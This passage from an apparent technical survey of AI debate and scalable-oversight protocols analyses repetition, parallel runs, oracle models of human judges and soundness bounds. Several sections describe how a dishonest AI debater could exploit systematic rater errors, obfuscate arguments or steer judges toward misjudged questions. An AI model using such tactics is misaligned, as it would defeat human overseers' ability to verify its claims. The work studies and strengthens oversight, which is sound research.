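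The errors of successive runs can be multiplied even though the prover remembers earlier runs and may change his play. This is because soundness holds against every strategy, including those that depend on what happened before. In the tenth run, the verifier tosses a new coin, and the prover's chance of guessing it is still 1/2, whatever he learned in the first nine.

If honest debaters sometimes lose, a single rejection proves little, so the verifier needs a majority vote over repeated runs. Suppose each run accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false claim with probability at most 2/5, and the verifier accepts when more than half of the runs accept. For a true claim, the expected share of acceptances is at least 0.6, so the vote is wrong only if the actual share falls short of its expected value by 0.1 or more. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of k independent yes-or-no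 results falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most e^(−2kt²). With t = 0.1, the chance of a wrong vote is at most e^(−0.02k), which drops below 1% at k = 231. The same bound holds for false claims.

The inequality is slightly wasteful, and an exact calculation shows that roughly 135 runs would do. But it gives a convenient general formula. If the verifier sets the threshold halfway between s and c, the number of runs needed for an error of ε is at most about

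2 ln(1/ε) / (c − s)²

Reducing the error from 1% to one in a million therefore only triples the number of runs, to 691, while halving the gap between c and s quadruples it.

The verifier can use a threshold other than one half. A lenient protocol with c = 0.95 and s = 0.45 needs 37 runs if the verifier accepts when more than 70% of them accept. With a bare majority, the same inequality gives 922 runs, because each run can accept a false claim with probability 0.45, only five percentage points below the threshold.

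### Ten runs under different rules

A reader who knows the rule for c = 1 may apply it to Theorem 6.2 and require ten acceptances out of ten. A false claim then passes with probability at most 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, but a true claim may pass with probability as low as 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The table shows the worst case the theorem allows, in which a true claim wins each run with probability 3/5 and a false one with probability 2/5.

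| Rule for accepting | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One run accepts | 60% | 40% |
| All of ten runs accept | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| At least one of ten runs accepts | 99.99% | 99.4% |
| At least six of ten runs accept | 63% | 17% |
| More than half of 231 runs accept | over 99% | under 1% |

The unanimous vote is hardly better than rejecting everything, even though it looks best in the last column. Ten runs are too few to separate 3/5 from 2/5 under any voting rule.

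### A protocol that catches a liar once in 1,024 debates

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 needs the opposite rule. It is simpler than prover-estimator debate and handles the same stable arguments. Alice still splits a claim into subclaims, but Bob no longer estimates probabilities. He draws one of her subclaims at random, and his skill lies in choosing how likely each one is to be drawn.

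He chooses them using a number called fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability number ρ of prover-estimator debate. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if changing Alice's answers on all of them would overturn her conclusion. If each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1, then ρ is the smallest possible total weight.

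Suppose a claim rests on a majority and Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support it. Overturning the majority requires changing 17 of those answers, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough. The total weight, ρ, is 66/17, or about 3.9, and it approaches 4 as the number of papers grows with two-thirds still in support. If Alice instead names 50 supporting papers out of 99, changing any one of them overturns the majority, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

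The weights need not be equal. Suppose the claim also requires that one shared dataset is genuine. A lie about the dataset is enough to overturn the conclusion, so that subclaim gets a weight of 1, and the total weight becomes 83/17. Bob then picks the dataset with probability 17/83 and each supporting paper with probability 1/83. Whether Alice lies about the dataset or about 17 papers, Bob has a 17/83 chance, or about 20%, of picking a lie.

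The parties agree beforehand on a limit for ρ and on the number of levels d. A debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no.
2. She splits the current claim into subclaims and answers each one. Her answers must combine, under the agreed rule, into the answer she gave for the current claim, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. If it exceeds the limit, she loses.
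4. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and it becomes the current claim.
5. After d levels, the human judge answers the remaining claim directly. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer.

An honest Alice always wins if she can find a suitable way to split the question, can answer every subclaim, and never exceeds the limit, so c = 1.

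The soundness proof is short. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, but her answers to the subclaims combine into it correctly. Then some of those answers must be wrong too, and correcting them all would change her conclusion. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block, with a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice must then defend a wrong answer one level down. After d levels, her wrong answer reaches the judge with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If she breaks a rule along the way, she loses sooner.

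Unlike in the 2018 debate about prime numbers, Bob doesn't have to know which answer is wrong. His honest strategy is a calculation and some random draws. For simple rules such as majorities, a developer could run it as ordinary code instead of relying on a model to learn it.

The drawback is that the honest Bob seldom wins any single debate against a liar. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, his guaranteed chance of catching her is only 1 in 4⁵ = 1,024 per debate. The soundness error of one run is therefore 1,023/1,024, far above the 1/2 that Definition 4.1 allows. Honesty is a dominant strategy here, but against the honest Bob its guaranteed advantage in one debate is about a tenth of a percentage point.

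An honest Alice never loses, so one loss proves that she lied, and the right rule is to repeat the debate and reject the claim after a single loss. The chance that a liar survives k runs is at most (1 − 1/1,024)ᵏ, which falls below 1% at 4,714 runs. A majority vote over the same runs could side with the liar almost surely, since the theorem guarantees only that she loses four or five of them on average. Even a vote with its threshold correctly placed between 1,023/1,024 and 1 would need about 9.7 million runs by the Hoeffding formula, which doesn't use the fact that an honest Alice never loses.

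That fact depends on Li and colleagues modeling the judge as a function that gives each question one fixed answer. If a human judge instead errs at random on one final question in a thousand, an honest Alice survives all 4,714 runs only 0.9% of the time. No other threshold restores the guarantee, because she may lose one run in 1,000, while a liar is guaranteed to lose only about one in 1,024.

The remedy is to use a majority vote within each run and keep the single-catch rule across runs. If the judge answers each final question three times independently and the majority answer counts, its error rate falls to about three in a million. An honest Alice then passes all 4,714 runs 98.6% of the time, and a liar is still almost as likely to be caught as before.

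### Why the number of runs cannot fall much further

Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, which limits how far a better protocol could reduce the 4,714 runs. If every step of an argument has fractional block sensitivity at least ρ, any method that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions of human judgement. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and an error of 1%, the minimum is 1,004 questions. The protocol puts one question to the judge per run, so it uses less than five times the minimum.

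The proof takes any method of checking and weights each final question by how often the method asks it when the claim is true. If the argument is this sensitive, some group of final questions receives at most 1/1,024 of the checker's questions on average, yet changing the answers to that group would make the main claim false. Suppose those answers are changed. A checker that asks 100 questions has at most a 100 in 1,024 chance, or about 10%, of asking one from the group. If it asks none of them, it sees exactly what it would have seen for the true claim and returns the same verdict.

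What follows assumes that the final questions are all different, since otherwise one human answer could settle many of them, and that human judgement is a black box the checker can only query. Li and colleagues conclude that a more efficient protocol for these problems would have to drop the black-box assumption, which every earlier theorem on debate shares.

The lower bound treats Bob and the judge as a single checker and counts both their questions, so "optimal" here does not mean the least possible human work, though it is easy to misread that way. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the same argument with a single question from the judge, but its honest debaters have to work through the whole tree of subclaims. With each claim split into 99 subclaims over five levels, that tree has about 9.5 billion final claims. Li and colleagues reduce the debaters' work but require more questions from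 the judge.

### Errors that return in every run

Repeating a debate averages out errors due to chance but does not remove errors with other causes. Several features of a debate look random but are not.

The 2018 debate about prime numbers has no randomness, so if Bob always disputes the left half, a lie on the right gets past him in every repetition. Repetition does help a Bob who errs at random and so beats a liar in only 12% of debates with twenty halvings. An Alice who states only correct counts never loses that game, so a single loss proves that Alice lied, and 36 repetitions catch a liar with 99% confidence. This works only if Bob's errors are independent from one run to the next. A network that always misjudges a particular position makes the same error every time it sees it, and a language model that always picks its most probable next word likewise gives the same reply to the same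 input.

The same applies to the draws in the October 2026 protocol. If a programmer starts every run from the same random seed, Bob follows the same path through the argument 4,714 times, and the chance of a catch may still be 1 in 1,024.

Partial reuse is harder to notice. Suppose someone has 231 runs of a protocol with c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, generated from 11 seeds with 21 runs each, and runs with the same seed always agree. The log contains 231 verdicts, but only 11 are independent, and a majority of 11 is wrong up to 25% of the time, not 1%.

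A judge can also make the same mistake each time. In the earlier example, a verifier misreads a smudged number in a list three times in ten. If he reads it afresh in every run, the protocol has c = 0.7 and s = 0.3, and a majority vote over 58 runs brings the error under 1%. But if the smudge makes a 4 look like a 9 to anyone who reads it, the dishonest Bob can point to it, and the verifier will see an odd number and reject the true claim in every run. His error rate over all smudges might still be three in ten, if three smudges in ten are of this kind, but repetition can only reduce the chance of error within a single case, not the share of cases he always gets wrong.

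Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the favourable case, in which each answer from the human oracle is a new, independent random draw. They list as an open problem what happens if the oracle is wrong on a fixed set of questions, whether of limited size or chosen at random. Theorem 6.2 does not cover this case, and a debater who can choose which questions reach the judge may steer towards those the oracle gets wrong.

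Repetition can also make a verdict look firmer than it is under the theorem. Suppose 55% of reviewers would approve a plan. Under Theorem 6.2, the claim is then neither true nor false. If Alice states the share correctly and Bob lets each draw go ahead, a majority vote over 231 runs accepts the plan about 94% of the time. That result correctly reflects that slightly more than half of reviewers approve, but a reader who sees an "amplified" verdict with a nominal error of 1% will probably conclude that the plan is good.

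Repeating a debate does not help a true claim that falls outside the conditions for completeness. Suppose 50 of 99 papers support a claim. With the limit at ρ = 4, an honest Alice who relies on that majority loses every debate, because Bob shows that a single error would overturn it.

### Runs held at the same time

Holding 231 debates one after another takes 231 times as long as holding one, so a developer will want to run them in parallel. The argument for multiplying errors then no longer applies as it stands, because it relied on the verifier tossing a new coin after the earlier runs had finished. A prover who receives all the questions together can let his answer in one run depend on the question in another.

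A single prover with unlimited computing power gains nothing when the runs are simultaneous rather than independent. *Parallel Repetition of Prover-Verifier Quantum Interactions* (2012) gives a strong form of the classical result, in which his best chance of winning at least t out of k simultaneous runs exactly equals his best chance in k independent runs. This covers both unanimous and majority votes.

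Two cooperating provers can do better. The standard example is a game by Uriel Feige, which the University of Washington's *Feige's Noninteractive Agreement (NA) 2P1R game* describes with players called Anna and Venkat. The verifier tosses a coin for each player, and each sees only their own result. Without communicating, each must name a player and say which side that player's coin showed. They win if they make the same claim and it is true.

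If both always talk about Anna's coin, she knows the answer and Venkat guesses, so they win half the time. Lecture notes from the University of Washington explain why they cannot do better. If they win with both of Venkat's possible coins when Anna's shows 0, he must always guess that hers shows 0, and then they lose whenever it shows 1. So they win on at most two of the four combinations.

If they played two games independently, they would win both with probability 1/4. They can do better by playing the games simultaneously. In game 1 both players make a claim about Anna's coin, and in game 2 both make a claim about Venkat's. Anna gives the result of her game 1 coin in both claims, and Venkat gives the result of his game 2 coin in both. If those two coins match, both claims agree and are true, so they win both games. Otherwise they lose both. They win the pair with probability 1/2, as often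 as they win a single game.

With this trick, their chance of winning each game is still 1/2, but the wins coincide. According to notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the tempting proof that the error must square fails because it assumes that a player's answer in one game depends only on the question in that game.

Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that such tricks eventually fail. If two cooperating provers win a one-round game with probability below 1, their chance of winning all of n simultaneous copies falls exponentially with n. This fall is slower than for independent runs, and in the version of the theorem on MIT OpenCourseWare its rate depends on the length of the provers' answers. *Parallel repetition*, a paper that simplifies Raz's proof, cites games by Feige and Verbitsky that show this dependence is real. In these games, the number of copies needed to reduce the error from 3/4 to 1/8 grows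 with the number of possible answers, whereas eight independent runs would be enough.

Raz's theorem also requires the verifier to draw the questions for each copy independently. Reusing randomness across copies would save effort, but *A No-Go Theorem for Derandomized Parallel Repetition* (2016) examines whether a similar theorem could hold for correlated questions and gives a negative answer for the cases it covers.

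### When soundness rests on a lock

Parallel repetition can fail to reduce error even with a single prover if the protocol is only computationally sound, meaning sound only against provers limited to polynomial time. In *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?*, Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor (1997) found four-round protocols whose error does not fall at all, for any polynomial number of copies. They also proved that the error of three-round protocols falls exponentially.

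Slides by Haitner (2009), in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*, retell the idea with locked safes, which stand for cryptographic commitments:

1. The verifier locks a secret bit, 0 or 1, in a safe and gives the safe to the prover.
2. The prover gives back a safe containing a bit of his own.
3. The verifier hands over the key to the first safe.
4. The prover opens the safe he gave back. The verifier accepts if the two bits match and the safes are different.

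A prover who cannot break the lock has to guess, so the soundness error is 1/2. Suppose he plays two games at once. Without knowing what either safe contains, he returns the verifier's safe from game 2 as his answer in game 1, and the safe from game 1 as his answer in game 2. When the verifier hands over both keys, the prover can open both safes, and he wins both games if the two secret bits are equal. This happens with probability 1/2, whereas he would win two independent games with probability 1/4.

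This is consistent with the result for a single prover with unlimited power. That prover could force the lock, so the soundness error against him would already be 1 in a single game.

In the simplified game, the swap works for two copies, but larger numbers of copies require other protocols. *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, by Pietrzak and Wikström, constructs a single protocol that resists any polynomial number of repetitions.

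Haitner fixed this by making the verifier slightly worse. In every round, the verifier has a small chance of stopping and accepting regardless of what the prover has sent. This slightly raises the error of a single run, but a cheating prover can no longer rely on one copy of the verifier to help him fool another, so simultaneous runs of the altered protocol do lower the error.

*A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia, 2021) proves that repetition lowers the error much faster than earlier bounds guaranteed. For a four-round protocol with an error of 1/2, ignoring constant factors, the new bound takes about 27 copies to reach 1%, while Haitner's original bound takes about 3,400. Independent runs would take seven. The paper also shows that its rate is the best possible for this repair.

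### What is known about simultaneous debates

Opposing debaters cannot pool their answers as Anna and Venkat do. In *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Gutoski and Watrous (2004) studied games in which one prover argues for accepting and the other for rejecting. They note that a majority vote over successive runs makes both errors exponentially small, as long as each error starts sufficiently below 1/2. For simultaneous runs, they proved a theorem about games with one turn per prover, and a later thesis, *Quantum Strategies and Local Operations* (2010), extended it to any number of rounds.

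The theorem covers k simultaneous runs with a verifier who accepts only if every run accepts. The soundness error falls from s to sᵏ, while the completeness error, the chance of rejecting a true claim, grows to at most k times its original value. If the verifier instead rejects only when every run rejects, the effects on the two errors swap. The result is useful when one error is already very small. With a completeness error of 0.001 and a soundness error of 0.4, five runs give a completeness error of at most 0.005 and a soundness error of about 0.01. With both errors at 2/5, as in Theorem 6.2, three runs raise the bound on the completeness error to 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

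The proof relies on a step that is also useful outside quantum games. If the claim is false, Bob is honest, and we can fix his strategy and treat him and the verifier as one combined verifier. Alice is then a single prover facing that verifier, so the single-prover theorem applies. In a debate without quantum messages, that theorem also covers majority votes, so 231 simultaneous debates are as good as 231 successive ones. Alice can read Bob's messages, but this makes no difference because the combined verifier can pass them on to her.

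All 4,714 debates in the October 2026 protocol can therefore run at the same time, provided that Bob makes fresh draws in each. The protocol allows Alice unlimited computing power, so the trick with the safes is not a threat.

The argument does not cover every kind of debate. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's strategy for keeping a dishonest Alice in check may depend on her strategy, so nobody can build it into the verifier before she chooses how to play all the runs together. When a debate is sound only against Alices with limited computing power, combining Bob with the verifier gives a protocol that is only computationally sound, so the counterexamples of Bellare and colleagues become relevant. No published theorem appears to settle either case.

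The remaining case is Theorem 6.2, where cross-examination splits a dishonest Alice into several copies. If we count Bob as part of the verifier, the copies are cooperating provers, like Anna and Venkat, and they may exchange several rounds of messages with the verifier. *Quantum Proofs* (2016) notes that the effect of parallel repetition is well understood only for two cooperating provers and one round of questions.

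With language models, a developer can avoid this difficulty. The trick in Feige's game works because Anna sees her coins from both games before she answers. If each debate has its own copies of Alice and Bob, and no copy sees anything from another debate, the runs are as separate as if they took place one after another, and 231 of them give the 1% error calculated from the formula. A developer can easily arrange this by starting each debate in an empty context. The separation would fail if copies in different debates shared a memory or scratchpad, or if one model received a batch of debates in a single prompt.

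## Treating the polynomial-time verifier as a human judge

Repetition can't correct a judge who makes the same mistake every time, so readers need to know what kind of judge a theorem assumes. In the 2018 theorem by Irving and colleagues, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm. A newcomer can easily picture a person instead, and conclude that a sensible person listening to two strong AI systems could settle any question in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm to gain intuition about debate, and their proof doesn't show that the result holds for human judges.

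### A judge for each problem

Theorem 1 shows that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a judge that makes debate work. The choice of judge may depend on the problem, so the theorem does not show that a single judge works for every problem.

The judge in the prime-counting debate is a program that adds numbers and tests one of them for primality. In a debate about a position in Go, the judge is a program that checks that the moves are legal and counts the score. Neither program could judge the other debate. For real debates, Irving and colleagues have in mind a human judge who gets the same instruction whatever the question. Their sample instruction is that the winner is the agent who "said the most useful true thing".

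A single judge can handle every PSPACE problem if a translator first turns each question into a formula that alternates "there is" and "for every". The same judge can evaluate all such formulas once the debaters have filled in the variables. But each problem needs its own translator, so the custom work moves from the judge to the translator. Nobody knows how to write either one for the problem of recognizing contracts that a careful lawyer would approve.

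### What "polynomial time" leaves out

"Polynomial time" describes how the number of steps grows as the input gets longer without limit. The term is neither true nor false of a person who can concentrate for an hour and reads about 15,000 words in that time, because that person never deals with longer inputs.

Polynomial time doesn't correspond to what people find easy. Adding ten million numbers takes linear time, but a person doing it by hand would almost certainly make a mistake. Solving logic puzzles probably takes exponential time in general, but a person can solve one with five yes-or-no variables by trying all 32 cases.

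The algorithm H also never makes a mistake. In the prime count for numbers of up to 200 binary digits, it checks 200 sums, the longest with nearly 60 decimal digits, and then tests a number of about 60 decimal digits for primality. A person with pen and paper who got 99.5% of the sums right would get all 200 right in only 37% of debates, and could not do the primality test. A person with a computer could do both, but the computer would then be acting as the judge.

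### People as an oracle

In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the verifier is still an algorithm with fixed rules, and it calls an oracle to get human judgments. In the caffeine example, the raters only judge whether the one study Bob disputes has a clear flaw, so they don't need to follow the debate. The same oracle can represent other outside information, such as search results or camera readings.

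The debaters can query the oracle too. In practice, a real person answers the verifier's queries, while a model answers the debaters' queries by predicting what a person would say. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debate without any human answers and trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. The completeness and soundness bounds assume a verifier with access to the oracle, so they describe the training game and not this later use.

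Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that the model may overstate the power of AI debaters, since it assumes that they can predict human judgement very accurately on any question. They ask whether debaters with an approximate version of the oracle would be enough.

The oracle also changes what "true" means. A claim is in the language if the written instructions, followed using the oracle's answers, end in yes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, sets a matching goal that training incentives should be the same as if unlimited human judgement were available. Debate under this model can save human effort but can't improve on what careful humans would have concluded.

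A debate protocol can have perfect soundness and still approve a bad law if its instructions are flawed, as the post's own example shows. Robert Moses never held elected office, but he drafted New York State laws in which a few phrases gave him great power, and the legislature passed them without noticing. Suppose the instructions are to ask legislators about each phrase and approve the law if they accept all of them. Moses's laws would then count as good, and a protocol with perfect soundness would approve them.

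An oracle for human judgement models the limits of people but not of machines, so Brown-Cohen and Irving add a second oracle for what the AI systems know and people don't. Either oracle may answer "I don't know". Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to justify to a person, so the full justification has a million steps. If Bob could name the wrong step, Alice would have to write out only her 1,000 steps and the 1,000 that justify the one he disputes. But Alice can make an obfuscated argument, which in the oracle model means filling her transcript with questions to which the second oracle also answers "I don't know", so that Bob can't tell which step to dispute.

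### Theorems that fail with an oracle

A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle's answers are. The 2018 theorem relativises because its proof describes a game in which the side with the right answer can force a win, and that side can still do so when the judge consults an oracle before naming the winner.

The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativise. IP is the class of problems for which one untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier, so the theorem seems to make Bob unnecessary. The proof turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions also have values at numbers other than 0 and 1. For example, with x = 2 and y = 3, "x or y" comes to −1.

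The prover then has to make claims about whole polynomials, and the verifier tests each claim at a random point. If the prover states a wrong polynomial of degree 3, that polynomial can agree with the right one at no more than three points. A verifier that does arithmetic modulo 1,009 has 1,009 points to choose from, so it misses the error at most 0.3% of the time.

To finish the check, the verifier has to evaluate the formula at the random point. If the formula contains a human judgement, a human would have to answer a question that doesn't exist. A lawyer can say whether clause 7 or clause 8 is valid, but there is no clause 7.4 between them to judge. The same obstacle prevents us from using the PCP theorem here, under which a verifier can check a suitably encoded solution by reading three randomly chosen bits of it.

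Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that both theorems are false when computations have access to a black box, or oracle. This does not refute IP = PSPACE, which was stated without an oracle and still holds. It would also hold with a trivial oracle that answers yes to everything, but it does not hold for every oracle.

A long contract shows why one prover is not enough. Suppose a contract has a million clauses and is acceptable only if lawyers would approve every one, but they would reject exactly one. A prover claims that the contract is acceptable. A verifier who can ask only 1,000 questions and picks clauses at random finds the bad clause 1 time in 1,000, and the answers about other clauses give no hint of where it is. In a debate, an honest Bob who can find the bad clause names it, and the verifier needs only one question to confirm that lawyers would reject it.

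AISI concludes from this that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Chen and colleagues aim to meet this requirement in their own work. The requirement makes sense wherever people supply the judgements, but where a program can do the checking, as Lean does for formal proofs, the verifier can inspect every step and the older theorems apply.

### Back to a single prover

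Chen and colleagues wanted a relativising protocol without a second debater. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can work efficiently for every computation, for the reason the contract illustrates: if the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the computation. They call it ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Their protocol for this case has three parts:

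1. The prover lists every question that the computation puts to people, with the answers.
2. The prover shows that the computation, given those answers, reaches the claimed result. This part involves only ordinary mathematics, so the older techniques work again.
3. The verifier picks some entries at random and puts those questions to real people.

Suppose the computation still reaches the right result when up to 2% of the answers to its questions are wrong. If the claimed result is false, more than 2% of the listed answers must be wrong. Each random check therefore has more than a 2% chance of exposing the prover, and 228 checks bring the chance of missing every wrong answer below 1%. The verifier needs the same 228 checks for a computation with ten thousand questions or ten million.

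Real tasks are harder because later questions often depend on earlier answers, so the verifier has to confirm that each listed question is the one the computation would have asked. Chen and colleagues solve this by making the prover send a checksum of every layer of questions and answers at the start. The prover and verifier then work back through the layers one at a time.

By this measure, the conclusion backed by 66 of 99 studies still holds if about 16% of the answers are wrong, while one wrong answer can change the conclusion about the million-clause contract. Li and colleagues point out that, for a single step of an argument, this robustness is a special case of the stability their debate protocol requires. Neither framework contains the other, though, because Chen and colleagues require the whole computation to be written down in advance, while Li and colleagues let Alice break up her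 claims as the debate proceeds.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few different answers would overturn isn't worth much. A developer can often add tolerance by rephrasing questions or asking several people. This tolerance can also allow for honest human error. Suppose a result survives wrong answers to 10% of a fixed list of questions, and people are wrong about 4% of them. Any set of answers that differs from theirs on at most 6% of the list differs from the truth on at most 10%, so a verifier who enforces the 6% limit still gets the right result. The calculation assumes that the 4% error rate holds for the questions on this list, not just for questions in general.

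They also prove that the verifier needs only one query when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, because such an oracle can answer the in-between questions. Any database of yes-or-no entries can be extended to such a polynomial, so the result could apply to a stored copy of the web, but no such extension is known for human judgement.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the robust case more efficient. The AI prover runs on the verifier's machine, so the verifier can save the model's state, ask for one entry in its records, restore the saved state, and ask for another. The model doesn't remember its first answer, so it can't adjust the second to fit. The protocol needs no cryptography, and even a prover with unlimited computing power gets a false result accepted at most one time in three. The number of human questions depends only on how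 many wrong answers the computation tolerates. The guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere that rewinding doesn't erase.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations with between 256 and about 67 million oracle calls. The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries to reduce the soundness error to about one in a trillion. For 76 random checks to miss a liar that rarely, each must have roughly a 30% chance of catching one, so these computations must tolerate wrong answers to about three questions in ten, which few important tasks can do. The oracle was the handwritten-digit classifier from the 2018 debate experiment, which always gives the same answer to the same question. The test shows that the protocol's mechanics work, but no people took part in it.

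### Giving up the black box

Li and colleagues' advice to drop the black-box assumption is compatible with AISI's rule. The rule identifies proofs that hold even when nobody understands how people reach their answers, and Li and colleagues' lower bound shows how much such proofs can achieve.

One way to stop treating the oracle as a black box is to assume a regular pattern in its answers, as Chen and colleagues do with their polynomial oracle. They present it as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. Human judgement has some regularities. For example, someone who accepts "A and B" usually accepts A. No one has yet proved a debate theorem from patterns like this.

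Developers already replace human judges with models whose internals they can inspect. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most debates. This predictor is a known network, so a verifier could in principle apply the non-relativising theorems to it. Those theorems would guarantee that a claim agrees with the predictor, but whether the predictor agrees with people would remain an empirical question.

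### A judge who is wrong about 1% of questions

Suppose a contract contains only sound clauses, and raters misjudge 1% of clauses, always the same ones. Alice says every clause is sound, Bob picks one, and the raters' verdict on it decides the debate. If Bob picks at random, the raters wrongly reject the contract 1 time in 100. If he knows which clauses they misjudge, he wins whenever the contract contains at least one of them.

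| Clauses in the contract | Wrong verdicts if Bob picks at random | Wrong verdicts if Bob knows the raters' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | more than 99.99% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the human judge errs on each clause independently with probability 1%. But Bob is likely to know which clauses the judge gets wrong, because debaters, honest or dishonest, have to learn to predict human answers in order to play well.

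Alice can also steer the judgment when she writes the plan that people will judge. If people would wrongly approve one bad plan in a hundred, and she can think of 500 bad plans, there is a 99.3% chance that they would approve at least one of them.

In the oracle model, the raters' misjudgments don't count as errors. The contract is unacceptable by definition if the raters would reject one of its clauses, and the honest Alice is the one who predicts this. A debater who truthfully defends the misjudged clauses loses. The theorem is still correct, but a reader who takes "honest" in its everyday sense will draw the wrong conclusion.

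Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the oracle to be flawed in practice, partly because developers train reward models to imitate human judgement from a limited number of samples. AISI calls systematic human error a major problem for debate and asks in its agenda whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit human bias.

There is reason to think steering would happen without anyone intending it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates AI agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight.

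Irving describes debate as a shortcut for asking people about every branch of a large tree of questions. If people have a systematic bias, even asking about every branch may give an unsafe answer, and then it does not matter how well the debate imitates that procedure. Irving is particularly worried about using debate to supervise automated safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

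### Letting Bob overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 AISI post by Irving, proposes a change to the debate rules. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob marks at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the verifier puts a marked question to a person, Bob may replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

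Bob now represents the worst possible pattern of human error. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would hold up under any pattern of human error. In the post, Irving doesn't claim this for debaters with realistic limits, though he expects something similar to hold.

The meaning of ε depends on whether it covers the questions people normally get or the questions trained debaters bring to the judge. People who are right about 99% of ordinary questions may be wrong about most of the strange ones that debaters learn to ask. Developers can observe the debaters' questions but may not know the ordinary ones, and the error rate on either set is still an assumption.

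A further difficulty, raised by a commenter, is that Bob may be able to mark all of Alice's evidence. Suppose the verifier counts a million questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark 10,000. Alice's argument about caffeine rests on 99 studies. If Bob chooses his marks after hearing the topic, he can mark all 99 and rewrite every answer, so a true claim loses although two-thirds of the studies support it. The commenter's example was whether a computer program ever halts, where Bob can rewrite everything relevant to one program because it is a tiny share of all programs. The rule then protects against flawed judges but greatly weakens completeness, unless Alice's evidence is spread across a substantial part of the set.

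The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without a known answer. One suggestion was to compare quick judgements with those of larger, more expert teams who take more time. The other was to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. Its proponent admitted that this method sets ε by what keeps the system useful rather than by what is safe.

Bob's list of marked questions would also be too long to write down. Irving solves this by saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about one question at a time, with a reset after each. The verifier samples questions to check that Cliff doesn't mark too many. Guan and colleagues also rely on restoring a model to an earlier state. In Irving's protocol, the snapshot has to have thought through its objections before the debate begins. This could be very hard, and the post doesn't solve this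 problem.

### A conversation as an interactive proof

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the verifier is the person who questions the language model. The claim is true or false regardless of what people think of it, and the person can make mistakes while checking. This is much closer to what a newcomer imagines a human judge to be, and it shows how much one has to assume about the person to prove a theorem.

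The model uses three probabilities for each round. The person carries out the check correctly with probability at least c, which does not denote completeness here. A false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability at most q. An honest language model gives a usable answer with probability at least a. A false claim then passes the round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), since in the worst case it passes every incorrectly executed check.

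The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by that bound, and the person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or the rounds run out. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the language model does. If acceptance takes K passed checks, the person accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least the product of a and c over those K rounds.

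The conference schedule example from Zhang and colleagues shows how demanding this is. With 100 requirements and one random check per round, q is 0.99. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time and wants δ = 0.05, the review takes 332 passed checks, but the example allows only 20 rounds. Even if the organiser completed all 332, the guaranteed probability of accepting a correct schedule would be 0.9³³², which is practically zero. An organiser who checks correctly 99.9% of the time needs 299 rounds, more than the 200 checks it takes to go through the whole list twice, and the guarantee is about 74%.

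Zhang and colleagues do give an example where small checks work better. A person has to judge whether one matrix is the product of two others. Multiplying them out is an exact test, but the person has an assumed 6.2% chance of making a mistake, which misses the 5% target. Multiplying both sides by a random vector instead takes far less arithmetic and exposes a wrong product at least half of the time. With five such checks, a false claim has at most a 3.3% chance of being accepted and a true one at least a 91% chance. This advantage depends on the paper's assumed figures for mental effort. If the full multiplication took half as much effort, it would meet both targets too.

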